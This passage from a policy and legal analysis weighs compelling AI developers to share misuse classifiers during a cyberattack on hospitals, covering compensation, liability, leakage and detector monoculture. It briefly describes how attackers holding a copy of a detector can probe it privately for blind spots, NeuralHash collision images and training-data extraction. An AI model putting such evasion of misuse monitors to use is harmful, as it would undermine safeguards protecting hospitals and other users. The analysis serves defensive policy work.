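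A contract of this kind would solve several of Birch's problems. It could specify hosted access, set a price, limit how many staff have access and let Birch test the connection between incidents, so that installation during an attack took hours instead of weeks. But developers would be hard to recruit. Arden has the better detector, so it expects to give more help than it receives, and a careless developer has little reason to pay for protection until it needs it.

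### How far developers will cooperate

Developers have good reasons to help each other without an order. A disaster involving one company's model would bring public anger and regulation on all of them. Arden also benefits if its rivals catch the attackers, who might otherwise return to its service under new names. Microsoft gave PhotoDNA to its competitors without being forced to. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced a plan to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes the three as locked in intense competition, so rivalry doesn't always prevent cooperation. Voluntary help may also be more useful to Birch, since an engineer who willingly answers questions by phone may help more than a reluctant company that sends only the files listed in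 an order.

Compulsion could also damage existing cooperation. If orders to share tools became common, Arden might stop describing its detectors to other developers, because it can't be ordered to share a tool that nobody knows about. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will similarly say less in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a duty to report to regulators.

The first argument against relying on goodwill is that no AI developer is known to have given a competitor its working misuse classifier, except for tools released to everyone. The plan to share information about copying protects the companies' own property, and PhotoDNA had little connection with the products on which Microsoft competed. Arden's classifier is different because Arden may win hospitals and banks as customers by being safer than Birch. The Forum itself says that the value of sharing "erodes quickly"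 when participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

The written promises are also vague. In the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, developers agreed to share more detailed information with "trusted actors" as appropriate. Pistillo and Stix found that neither this commitment nor the other voluntary frameworks clearly specified what companies must share and when. A company can keep such a promise without giving Birch anything useful.

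Lawyers disagree about how much the law prevents sharing. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets developers share. The Forum's members would benefit from that clarity. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested an antitrust exemption for such work, while OpenAI's policy chief thought none was needed. The lawyers' main worry was that the companies might jointly restrict output. Giving Birch a detector doesn't restrict anyone's output, though a joint decision about which customers to ban could look like a boycott. GIFCT and Lantern reduce that risk by letting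 each company decide what to do with a match.

A deal might fail over price even without legal doubts. Suppose Arden would want $20 million to risk its secrets, Birch would pay at most $5 million to improve its service, and sharing the tool would save hospitals $60 million. The two companies can't agree on a price, although sharing would leave society $40 million better off even if we count only the benefit to hospitals. A government could get the tool by offering Arden $20 million, so this example supports public payment before compulsion. An order becomes necessary only if Arden refuses any reasonable offer, or if bargaining takes longer than the hospitals can wait.

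### Restricting the developer without the tool

A government could also leave Arden alone and tell Birch and Cole to restrict their services. Birch can't tell the attackers from security engineers, but it can probably tell security work from recipes and homework, which is much easier. It could therefore refuse all help with breaking into networks except to customers whose identity it had checked. Anthropic's initial block on biology queries in Fable 5 was similarly broad. Meserole describes two programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, that already give vetted security specialists access to advanced cyber capabilities.

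The earlier example allows a rough comparison. A restriction could begin almost at once, so it would apply to all 20 hospitals that the group intends to attack instead of the 15 that remain after a tool is installed. The group still uses Birch and Cole for 80% of its attacks. If the restriction raises the proportion that they stop from 10% to 90%, and the attackers complete half of the stopped attacks by other means, it protects

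20 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 6.4 hospitals

compared with three under the sharing order. The result is sensitive to the last assumption. A blanket refusal is obvious to the attackers, so they might switch to an open-weight model sooner than they would if a hidden classifier were quietly catching them. If they completed 80% of the stopped attacks elsewhere, the restriction would protect fewer than three hospitals.

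Some of the harm would fall on honest customers. Hospital security staff might need Birch's model during the attack and be blocked, as Hugging Face's staff were. Checking identities takes time, and attackers can steal a verified customer's access key. A complete suspension would also harm customers who have nothing to do with security.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. It is therefore practical to restrict a model to selected customers for days or weeks.

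The same events show how easily a government could misuse it. The executive order signed ten days before the export controls stated that its provisions on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that officials created a licensing system anyway, in near-total secrecy. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those safeguards would be as important for an order against Birch as for one against Arden.

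The choice between the two orders depends partly on who should bear the cost. Birch earns money from the service that the attackers are using, and it decided how much to spend on detection. If Arden always had to help Birch, both would have less reason to build good detectors. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Before the attack, that was probably Birch, which could have hired more investigators or signed a contract for help.

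During the attack, Arden may be able to prevent the harm at lower cost than Birch, because it already has the tool and hosted screening costs it much less than a shutdown would cost Birch and its customers. Birch may not have been careless, since perhaps Arden developed its classifier only because the group happened to attack through its service first, and the group moved to Birch after Arden banned it. These are reasons to ask Arden for help, but they don't make Arden responsible for Birch's security. A fair starting point is for Birch to accept limits on the dangerous part of its own service and to pay for any help that lets it lift them.

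A restriction would also change the negotiations. If it cost Birch $1 million a day, Birch would be willing to pay much more for hosted access. But Arden might win some of Birch's customers while the restriction lasted, so it could profit from prolonging the talks. Officials would need to set a deadline for the talks and watch for stalling by the seller.

### The result in Arden's case

Birch and Cole already have Arden's list of threat indicators, but they have no way to separate this group's requests from ordinary security work, and open tools can't provide one. Arden has refused to hand over copies of its tool, but nobody has yet asked it to keep the tool on its own servers and sell the verdicts. That arrangement would greatly reduce the risk of the tool leaking to the attackers.

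An immediate sharing order would therefore fail the necessity test. The government should first have Birch and Cole limit help with network intrusion to verified customers, which on the figures above may protect more hospitals than the order would. In Europe, the AI Act may provide the power to require this. At the same time, the government should offer to buy hosted screening from Arden and allow about a week to reach an agreement, since a delay of that length would do little harm while the restriction is working.

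If Arden refused a reasonable offer, an order for hosted access could become necessary if attackers were getting past the restriction with stolen or false identities, or if the restriction were keeping too many defenders from the help they need. The order could be narrow. Suppose 2% of Birch's 10 million daily conversations involve security work. Birch would send only those 200,000 to Arden and keep the rest private. Arden's text classifier can process them without its probe. This would take more computing power, but the increase would be tolerable for so small a share of the traffic.

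An order for the classifier's weights, the labelled examples or the account-linking system would still fail the necessity test as long as hosted access worked. That would change if Arden couldn't supply enough capacity, if the law prevented Birch from sending its customers' conversations outside the company, or if tests showed that the text classifier missed the attackers without a probe rebuilt for Birch's model. The government would have to prove that such an obstacle existed before it asked for the next, more intrusive form of sharing.

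## Compensation and liability

If a government orders Arden to screen Birch's traffic or hand over its files, Arden can usually demand payment. The amount depends on whether the law measures the cost of building the tool, the value of using it, or the advantage Arden loses when competitors have it too.

### The right to payment in the United States

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The leading case applying this rule to trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, let the EPA rely on those data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, and release much of the data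 to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. To decide whether the government has taken such property, courts usually weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact and its interference with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The Court decided Monsanto's case on the company's expectations, which depended on what the federal pesticide law, FIFRA, provided for when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

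| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets or use them for competitors without consent | Yes, unless arbitration fully made up the loss |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and payment, with public access to most safety data | No |

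The Court also accepted that the EPA's policy served a public use, although it mainly benefited Monsanto's competitors, who didn't have to repeat the company's research. A sharing order therefore wouldn't be unconstitutional just because Birch gained from it.

Arden never gave its classifier to a regulator in exchange for a permit, so the government would struggle to argue that Arden had accepted the risk of disclosure. The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) supports Arden. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand, and allowed officials to publish them if this "could reduce risks to public health". Judge Torruella distinguished the claims Monsanto had lost because the tobacco companies, unlike Monsanto, hadn't volunteered their information. He also reasoned that a state can't destroy an owner's expectations merely by passing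 a disclosure law. A second judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and the third dissented, so the opinion is a weaker precedent than the outcome suggests.

The same companies had complied with a Texas law that required similar lists but barred the state from publishing trade secrets. An order that required Birch to keep Arden's tool secret would likewise be easier to defend than one that made the tool public. But Birch, unlike Texas, would receive a competitor's secrets.

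In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter approach to physical property. A federal program required raisin growers to give the government 47% of their crop in one season and 30% in the next. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and over $200,000 more for not complying. The Court held that the government must pay whenever it physically takes personal property, regardless of the owner's expectations or the economic impact.

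Arden would argue that this rule covers copied files, and the government would reply that Arden still had the originals. The Court has never decided whether taking a trade secret can count as a physical taking. But even under the flexible test, Arden would have a strong claim to payment for a full handover. In Monsanto's case, the Court held that the owner's continued use of the data was irrelevant because the property's value lay in keeping competitors from using it.

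*Horne* also makes it harder for the government to argue that Arden accepted sharing orders by choosing to sell AI. The Court held that selling raisins across state lines isn't a special government benefit for which growers must give up constitutional rights. Voluntary government programs are different. In September 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim against Medicare's drug price negotiations because companies could withdraw, according to *Bristol Myers Squibb Co. v. Becerra; Janssen v. Becerra* (2025) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the program. By that reasoning, the government could make readiness to share detection tools a condition of its AI contracts, and a developer that signed would have a weaker takings claim later.

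Other recent rulings are less favorable to owners. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected drug companies' general challenge to an Oregon law that let the state publish trade secrets in the public interest. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, the industry asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack protected expectations in their secrets. *SCOTUS considers PhRMA challenge to trade secret disclosures* (Serebrov, 2026) reported that the challenge was still pending in late June 2026. If the justices adopted such a rule, every new AI regulation could weaken Arden's claim.

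One case already concerns AI. The developer xAI claimed that California took its trade secrets by requiring developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls this duty modest on its face. In March 2026, a federal court found that the claim was unlikely to succeed as xAI had pleaded it, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but thought xAI had described its own too abstractly. Arden would need to identify the files it wanted to protect and explain their value. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the California law also covers systems built before it existed, when developers had no notice of the duty. Arden could also argue that it had no notice if a legislature passed a sharing law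 after Arden had built its classifier.

### The European counterpart

Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, "subject to fair compensation being paid in good time for their loss". It also allows the law to regulate the use of property where the general interest requires it, without expressly requiring compensation. A separate sentence protects intellectual property.

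Arden would call an order to share its labelled examples a deprivation, while the government would call it a regulation of use, since Arden could keep using the examples itself. No known ruling of the Court of Justice settles which description fits a compelled transfer of trade secrets.

The Court has sometimes allowed governments to impose heavy losses without payment. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), it held that EU law didn't require Britain to compensate fish farmers for stock they were ordered to destroy to control disease. An order to share Arden's classifier without payment would be much harder to justify, because the government would want the classifier for its usefulness, whereas the fish endangered other farms.

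### Safety data that competitors must share

Two established systems make companies share information with competitors for payment.

Under FIFRA, a company that registers a pesticide with a new active ingredient has ten years of exclusive use of its data. A competitor can rely on other data, or on this data once the ten years end, if it offers to pay the original company. The requirement to offer payment ends 15 years after the data was submitted. If the companies can't agree on a price within 90 days of the offer, either can start binding arbitration. A court can review the award only for fraud or misrepresentation. If the original company refuses to negotiate or arbitrate, it forfeits payment, and if the competitor refuses, it can lose its registration.

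The statute contains no formula for the price. Arbitrators usually start with what the studies cost and divide it among the companies that rely on them. Some have awarded more. In an early dispute between the chemical companies Stauffer and PPG, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer a share of its testing costs and a royalty on PPG's sales. In Monsanto's case, a lower court had objected that the lack of standards made the scheme arbitrary, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule on that objection before any arbitration had taken place. The Court later held in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985) that Congress could send these disputes to binding arbitration with little court review.

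A contested FIFRA arbitration can take more than a year, though no official average is known. The competitor doesn't have to wait, because the law forbids the EPA from delaying a registration while the companies argue about price.

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to submit safety data. To avoid repeated animal tests, a newcomer must ask earlier registrants for existing studies on vertebrates. The companies must make every effort to share the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. If a month of talks fails, the newcomer can ask the European Chemicals Agency for permission to refer to the studies, which the agency can grant once the newcomer has paid a share of the cost. The agency doesn't set the final price. An earlier registrant that supplies the full study report can claim an equal share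 of the cost in a national court, where a dispute may take years.

REACH and FIFRA both allow access before the final price is settled, which is what an emergency requires. An EU rule from 2016 also makes companies itemize their costs, so a newcomer can check that it is paying for the study and not for the other company's general overheads. Developers could itemize the costs of their tools in a similar way before an incident.

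A safety study is much easier to share than a misuse classifier. Regulators already hold the study and can rely on it without giving the newcomer a copy, whereas Birch needs a working copy of the classifier. The cost of a study is also easier to establish because there is an invoice, while Arden's engineers may have built the classifier alongside other products. Attackers who study a classifier could make it less accurate, which isn't true of a toxicity test. FIFRA's ten years of exclusive use would also be unsuitable during an attack, because it would block sharing of the newest tool, which is likely to be the most valuable.

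FIFRA protects know-how more strongly than test results. The EPA normally can't publish information that reveals manufacturing or quality-control processes unless it first determines that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Arden's weights and thresholds are more like those processes than like test results.

### Adequate remuneration under the EU's crisis licence

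Under Article 9 of the European Union's crisis licensing regulation, the licensee pays compensation, and the Commission sets the amount and the deadline. It must consider the economic value of the licensed activities and the circumstances of the case, including any public support for developing the invention. A licensee that doesn't pay faces the regulation's fines and daily penalties.

Recital 32, in the preamble, explains how the Commission should assess economic value. It should consider the gross revenue the licensee expects from using the licence, the fee that a reasonable owner and a reasonable licensee would have agreed on voluntarily, and how far the owner has already recovered its research and development costs. If the owner hasn't recovered them, the Commission should make sure that the payment is proper. Humanitarian grounds can matter too. Only the general instruction on economic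 value and the reference to public support also appear in the binding article, so the Commission would have considerable freedom in weighing the rest.

The revenue test suits a vaccine better than a detector. Birch wouldn't sell Arden's classifier, so it would earn no direct revenue from the licence. The hypothetical fee would be a better guide, although the payment would cover only Arden's patent. If the licence covered a patent application that the patent office later rejected, Arden would have to refund the money.

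### Three values for the same classifier

Suppose Arden's tool cost $12 million to build, a fair fee is $500,000 a month for each recipient, and Birch and Cole need it for three months. Arden says sharing it would destroy a competitive advantage worth $20 million.

| Measure | Calculation | Payment to Arden | Closest legal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of cost | $12 million ÷ 3 companies × 2 recipients | $8 million | REACH |
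| Fee for use | $0.5 million × 2 recipients × 3 months | $3 million | Article 9 of the EU regulation |
| Lost advantage | Value of the secret before sharing, minus its value afterwards | Up to $20 million | US takings clause |

Even if the companies agreed on every figure, they could still disagree about the payment. Cost sharing suits a permanent transfer, because Birch and Cole would benefit from work they hadn't paid for. A monthly fee suits temporary use. It is also the usual result under section 1498, the US law on government use of patents and copyrights, because courts often calculate compensation as a reasonable royalty.

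Under the takings clause, compensation depends on what the owner loses. In *Horne*, the Court applied the normal measure, the property's market value when the government takes it. In Monsanto's case, the Court found that the value of the company's secrets lay in the competitive advantage it gained from exclusive access. This supports Arden's measure, but Arden must still prove the $20 million.

A simple estimate of the loss is

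loss = a × t

where a is the extra yearly profit that Arden earns because only it has the tool, and t is the number of years before competitors would have caught up anyway. If Arden earns an extra $10 million a year and competitors would need two years, the loss is $20 million. If they would have built something equally good in six months, it is $5 million. Evidence about how quickly detectors go out of date would therefore matter more than Arden's development accounts.

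If Birch and Cole use the tool through hosted access for three months and Arden keeps its secrets, Arden loses three months of its advantage, worth $2.5 million. A fee of $3 million would cover that loss but might not also cover Arden's computing and staff costs. If Arden already sold hosted screening, the government could avoid much of the valuation dispute by buying it through a rated order under the Defense Production Act. The regulations forbid a supplier to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one.

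Arden shouldn't receive both the $8 million and the $20 million, because it spent the development money to obtain the advantage. Public support also changes the calculation. If a government grant had paid $3 million of the $12 million, an equal division of the remaining $9 million would give Arden $6 million.

### Who pays and when

FIFRA, REACH and Article 9 all make the recipient pay. This is reasonable when the recipient earns money from the shared information, and it would give Birch a reason to build its own detector next time. But hospitals and their patients benefit from the tool too. If Birch had to pay its half of a $20 million award, it might prefer to shut down the affected service, and a small developer might be unable to pay.

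Under American takings law, the companies that receive a tool and the government could share the cost of compensating its owner. In Monsanto's case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company first had to seek payment through arbitration with the other companies. If arbitration left part of a taking uncompensated, Monsanto could sue the government for the rest under the Tucker Act, which allows constitutional claims for money against the United States. If an arbitrator made Birch and Cole pay Arden $8 million and a court later valued the loss at $20 million, the government would owe the remaining $12 million.

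A government can usually take property first and pay for it later. *Horne* traced the takings clause partly to Magna Carta, which forbade royal officials to take corn without paying immediately unless the seller agreed to wait. Under modern American law, a court won't block an authorized federal taking for a public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The judges in *Reilly* did block the Massachusetts law, but Holland & Knight (2004) questioned whether the takings clause ever allows that remedy, since it provides only for compensation. The tobacco companies in that case also couldn't have sued a state for compensation under the Tucker Act.

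A takings claim works only if the order is lawful. If the Defense Production Act didn't authorize a transfer of Arden's files, Arden might be unable to claim compensation for the transfer as a taking. It would therefore have good reason to ask a court to suspend the order before complying, and to reserve its claim for money. The EU Charter requires compensation to be paid "in good time", which allows payment after the transfer but not years of delay.

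A statute could combine immediate access with a provisional payment. Birch and Cole could pay $1 million for the first month, and an arbitrator could settle the full amount later with interest. The state could guarantee the balance in case either company became insolvent. No current law provides for this arrangement for detection tools.

The hardest question is whether Arden should profit from the emergency. In the earlier example, restricting its service cost Birch $1 million a day. Birch might rationally pay up to $90 million to avoid 90 days of restrictions, compared with its $1.5 million share of the ordinary fee. Recital 32 refers to a reasonable voluntary agreement but doesn't specify whether the imagined negotiation takes place before or during the attack, which could affect the compensation more than any other factor.

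American courts have limited this kind of windfall. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat the government requisitioned during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner wasn't entitled to the increase in value caused by the government's own wartime demand. It is unclear whether the government may deduct value added by its own regulatory programs, according to the National Law Review's *Taking and Valuing Raisins*.

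Arden's bargaining power during the attack comes mostly from the danger to patients, though it can fairly say that it invested when others didn't and that a high price would reward preparation. A sensible rule would fix the tool's value as of the day before the incident and add the actual cost of helping, with a normal profit on Arden's computing and staff time. Arden would still earn more than a developer with a worse tool, but waiting wouldn't increase its payment. A legislature could also apply a forfeiture rule like FIFRA's to a source developer that refused to discuss the price. Whether such a rule would discourage future investment is part of the broader argument about the risks of compulsion.

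### When the shared tool fails

A classifier can miss an attack on a hospital or stop an honest customer from working. It may be hard to decide who caused either mistake. The developer trained the classifier, but the company using it may have chosen a threshold that let the attackers through, or ignored a correct alert.

Section 707 of the US Defense Production Act protects a company from damages and penalties for anything it does, or fails to do, "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. This protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. Section 707 is also one of the Act's few permanent sections.

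Section 707 most clearly protects a company against claims from customers whose orders have to wait. If Arden delayed screening for its bank customers to make room for Birch, the banks couldn't recover damages for the delay. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court extended similar protection to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late because it gave priority to military work during the Vietnam War, partly at officials' informal request.

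Section 707 is less certain to protect Arden if the tool misses an attack. The hospital would argue that a bad classifier caused its losses, not Arden's compliance with the order. Arden would answer that it would never have supplied Birch without the order, and that the word "indirectly" in section 707 covers the consequences. Arden's argument would be strong if it had warned officials that the tool might not work on Birch's traffic, and weak if it had hidden a known defect. No known ruling applies section 707 to a detection tool.

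Section 707 wouldn't reimburse Arden if it lost or settled a lawsuit. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, sought repayment of what they had spent on veterans' claims. The Supreme Court refused, holding that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". Arden would need a separate government promise to cover its costs.

Birch might have no protection. If the order requires Arden to provide screening but doesn't require Birch to use it, Birch isn't complying with an order when it blocks a customer. The government could fix this by ordering Birch to apply the tool and specifying the threshold and response. Otherwise Birch would have to rely on its contracts, which may let it refuse suspicious requests.

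False alarms could easily cost more than the fee for the tool. At the earlier rate of about 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations a day, a loss of $20 each would total $18 million over 90 days. If Birch screened only its 200,000 daily conversations about security work and wrongly flagged 1% of them, the loss would be $3.6 million. Many customers would never sue over $20, but the smaller loss is another reason to keep an order narrow.

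The EU's crisis licence gives neither company a special defence. Recital 16 leaves product liability to ordinary EU and national law, and the regulation has no equivalent of section 707. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software. It makes manufacturers liable for deaths, injuries and some property damage caused by their defective products, even if they weren't negligent. An injured patient would still have to show that the classifier was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury. A customer that lost only business income would need another claim, probably under its contract with Birch.

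Complete immunity would remove much of the companies' reason to test the tool or correct mistakes. But if Arden carried all the risk of a system it had refused to supply, it would have a strong reason to resist the order. Each party could instead be liable for what it controls. Arden would be liable for concealing known defects or deliberately supplying a faulty version, and Birch for its thresholds, reviewers and treatment of blocked customers. The state would cover losses that occurred even though both companies had followed the order carefully, because it had decided to use the tool before anyone could test it properly.

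## Risks of compelled disclosure

Compensation can repay Arden for a lost advantage, but it can't make a leaked classifier secret again. It also doesn't help customers whose private conversations are in the training data, or hospitals that depend on a detector attackers have learned to avoid. The evidence about these risks comes mainly from computer security, photo scanning and the history of patents.

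### Leakage

Attackers who have a copy of a detector can test requests against it in private until they know what it misses. Outsiders can study such a copy quickly. By August 2021, Apple had put an early version of NeuralHash, its software for recognizing known photographs, in the iPhone's operating system. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) reports that outsiders took barely two weeks to work out how it functioned. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made images that NeuralHash mistook for different ones. The AI developer Anthropic reported in September 2026 that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards.

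The companies that receive a tool can also leak it. Microsoft tells security firms in its Active Protections Program about flaws in its products before the public learns of them, so they can prepare defences. According to Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012), it removed the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech from the program for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. TechCentral (2021) reported that Microsoft was considering changes to the program, which then had 81 participants, after a suspected leak preceded attacks on thousands of Exchange email customers. In 2025, Microsoft investigated whether another leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software. It then limited access for participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Even an honest recipient of Arden's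 tool could similarly have to hand it to a foreign state.

Each additional holder increases the risk. If n holders each have an independent chance p of leaking the tool in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder independently has a 2% chance of leaking a tool, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one holder, about 6% with three and about 11% with six. If one of the six is careless and has a 10% chance, the total rises to almost 19%. Real risks aren't fully independent, because one contractor or software flaw can expose several holders at once.

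In the earlier example, the order protected three hospitals. Giving copies to Birch and Cole raises the yearly chance of a leak by about four percentage points, so a leak would have to cause about 77 further break-ins before the expected harm cancelled that benefit. If Birch's security were so poor that it had a 30% chance of leaking the tool, about ten break-ins would be enough. On these assumptions, the risk of a leak is a better reason to exclude a careless recipient than to refuse all sharing.

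A rule in computer security suggests that Arden shouldn't rely on secrecy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Abelson and colleagues apply this principle to scanning systems and want the systems' designs open to inspection.

A classifier's closest equivalent to a cryptographic key is its weights and thresholds, which Arden could keep secret even if it published the general design. Arden could retrain the classifier after a leak, but this takes longer than changing a key, and the new version might share some of the old one's weaknesses.

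Published safeguards are still useful. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3 or gpt-oss-safeguard, and in November OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how to use its classifier for child abuse images and describing the classifier's known limitations. Openness helps outsiders find faults, and even a well-known detector stops careless or unskilled people. No known study measures how much more often skilled attackers succeed once they have a copy of the detector.

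Apple planned to run NeuralHash on phones, where outsiders could examine it, and to check the matches with a second hash function kept secret on its servers. A sharing order could similarly let Arden withhold one stage of its detector, so that a leak wouldn't reveal everything that protects its own service.

### Dangerous and private contents

Arden's training examples include working attack commands, and the training examples for a biological classifier might include detailed answers about dangerous pathogens. If this material leaked, it could help even attackers who weren't trying to evade the detector. Arden could remove the most dangerous examples before a transfer, but a classifier that Birch trained on the rest might then be least able to detect the most dangerous requests.

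Sharing only the weights reduces this hazard but does not eliminate it. Abelson and colleagues cite repeated demonstrations that researchers can extract sensitive training data from a trained model. In 2021 they thought the only real defence was to run the model on a trusted server and cut off anyone whose queries looked like an attempt to extract that data.

Even hashes can reveal more than their owners expect, despite Microsoft's assurance about PhotoDNA. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz, who decoded PhotoDNA hashes into 26-by-26-pixel grey thumbnails. A viewer could identify a person in some of them if the face filled most of the original picture.

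Arden's logs also contain private conversations, including those of customers it wrongly suspected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies in an emergency, though an emergency can make a legal ground for sharing easier to establish. A company may use personal data when this is necessary to protect someone's life, to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or to pursue a legitimate interest, such as network security, that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. An American order alone wouldn't create such a legal obligation. Health information, which a hospital's conversations might include, needs a further justification. Even with a legal ground for sharing, Arden could send only what Birch needed, and both companies would have to keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer needed it.

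A 2025 amendment to British data protection law put responding to an emergency, as defined in the Civil Contingencies Act, on a list of recognised legitimate interests. A company relying on the list doesn't have to weigh that interest against its customers' interests, but its use of the data must still be necessary for the emergency response.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give messages to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. This exception doesn't let them give messages to another company, such as Birch. They may, however, give another company account records that reveal no message content. No known ruling settles how far the Act covers AI chatbots.

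These rules are manageable for a text classifier, because Arden can remove names from the examples or replace real conversations with synthetic ones. They are much harder to satisfy for the account-linking system, whose purpose is to identify people.

With hosted access, Birch sends the private conversations to Arden. A design like that of a new Anthropic service could limit what Arden keeps. The service, which opened for public testing on November 23, looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The customer holds the encryption keys, and its own security team reviews suspicious transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Anthropic receives information about the alerts but can't read the prompts or answers.

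Birch could ask for the same terms, with its own staff reviewing Arden's alerts. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's service monitors conversations with Anthropic's own model, which has to process them anyway. Arden would process a competitor's conversations only to screen them, and Birch would have to trust Arden to delete its temporary copies.

### Reliance on one detector

Suppose Arden's detector misses 10% of attack methods, while Birch's and Cole's each miss 30%. If their errors are independent, fewer than 1% of methods get past all three. If Birch and Cole then replace their detectors with Arden's, they each catch more attacks, but 10% of methods now get past all three companies. No company can warn the others about these attacks because none of them detects them.

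Birch would do better to run Arden's detector alongside its own. On the same assumptions, it would then miss only 3% of methods, although it would have to deal with false alarms from both detectors.

Detectors rarely make completely independent errors. Abelson and colleagues report that a change that hides a picture from one hashing method is likely to hide it from many others. A second detector therefore adds the most protection when it works differently from the first.

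*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection method used at Anthropic. After Claude answers a user, it receives a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation's safety. On Claude Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Yet since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. These are the company's own results, but they are good evidence that a lower-scoring detector can find misuse that a better one misses.

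Birch could try this without receiving any of Arden's secrets, by asking its own model to assess its conversations. The quality of the assessments would depend on Birch's model, but the method would probably miss different cases than Arden's classifier. A sharing order should therefore require Birch to keep its existing detectors running.

### Incentives to build detectors

If governments can take a good detector, developers may spend less on building one. The best evidence on compulsory licensing and invention comes from the First World War. The US government confiscated 4,706 German-owned American patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, according to a Cato Institute summary. The licences were non-exclusive, and the firms paid royalties.

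In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) examined nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, comparing the change in fields with licences to the change in fields without them. Licensing increased invention by Americans by 20%, which is unsurprising because they gained access to the patents. The effect on the inventors who lost control of those patents is more relevant to Arden. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, possibly because competition from the American licensees pushed German firms to invent more.

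In *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (1977), Scherer found no sign that companies ordered to license their patents in antitrust cases did less research than comparable companies. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues studied the 1956 settlement that made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents without royalties. They found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, but not in telecommunications equipment, the market that Bell dominated.

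This research weakens the claim that compulsory licences generally destroy the incentive to invent, but it is weaker evidence about Arden. The licences covered patents, which are already public, whereas a sharing order could reveal secrets. The wartime licences also followed an unusual event, but a standing law might affect investment before anyone used it. Finally, a company can keep quiet about a detector more easily than it can hide a patent from the government that granted it.

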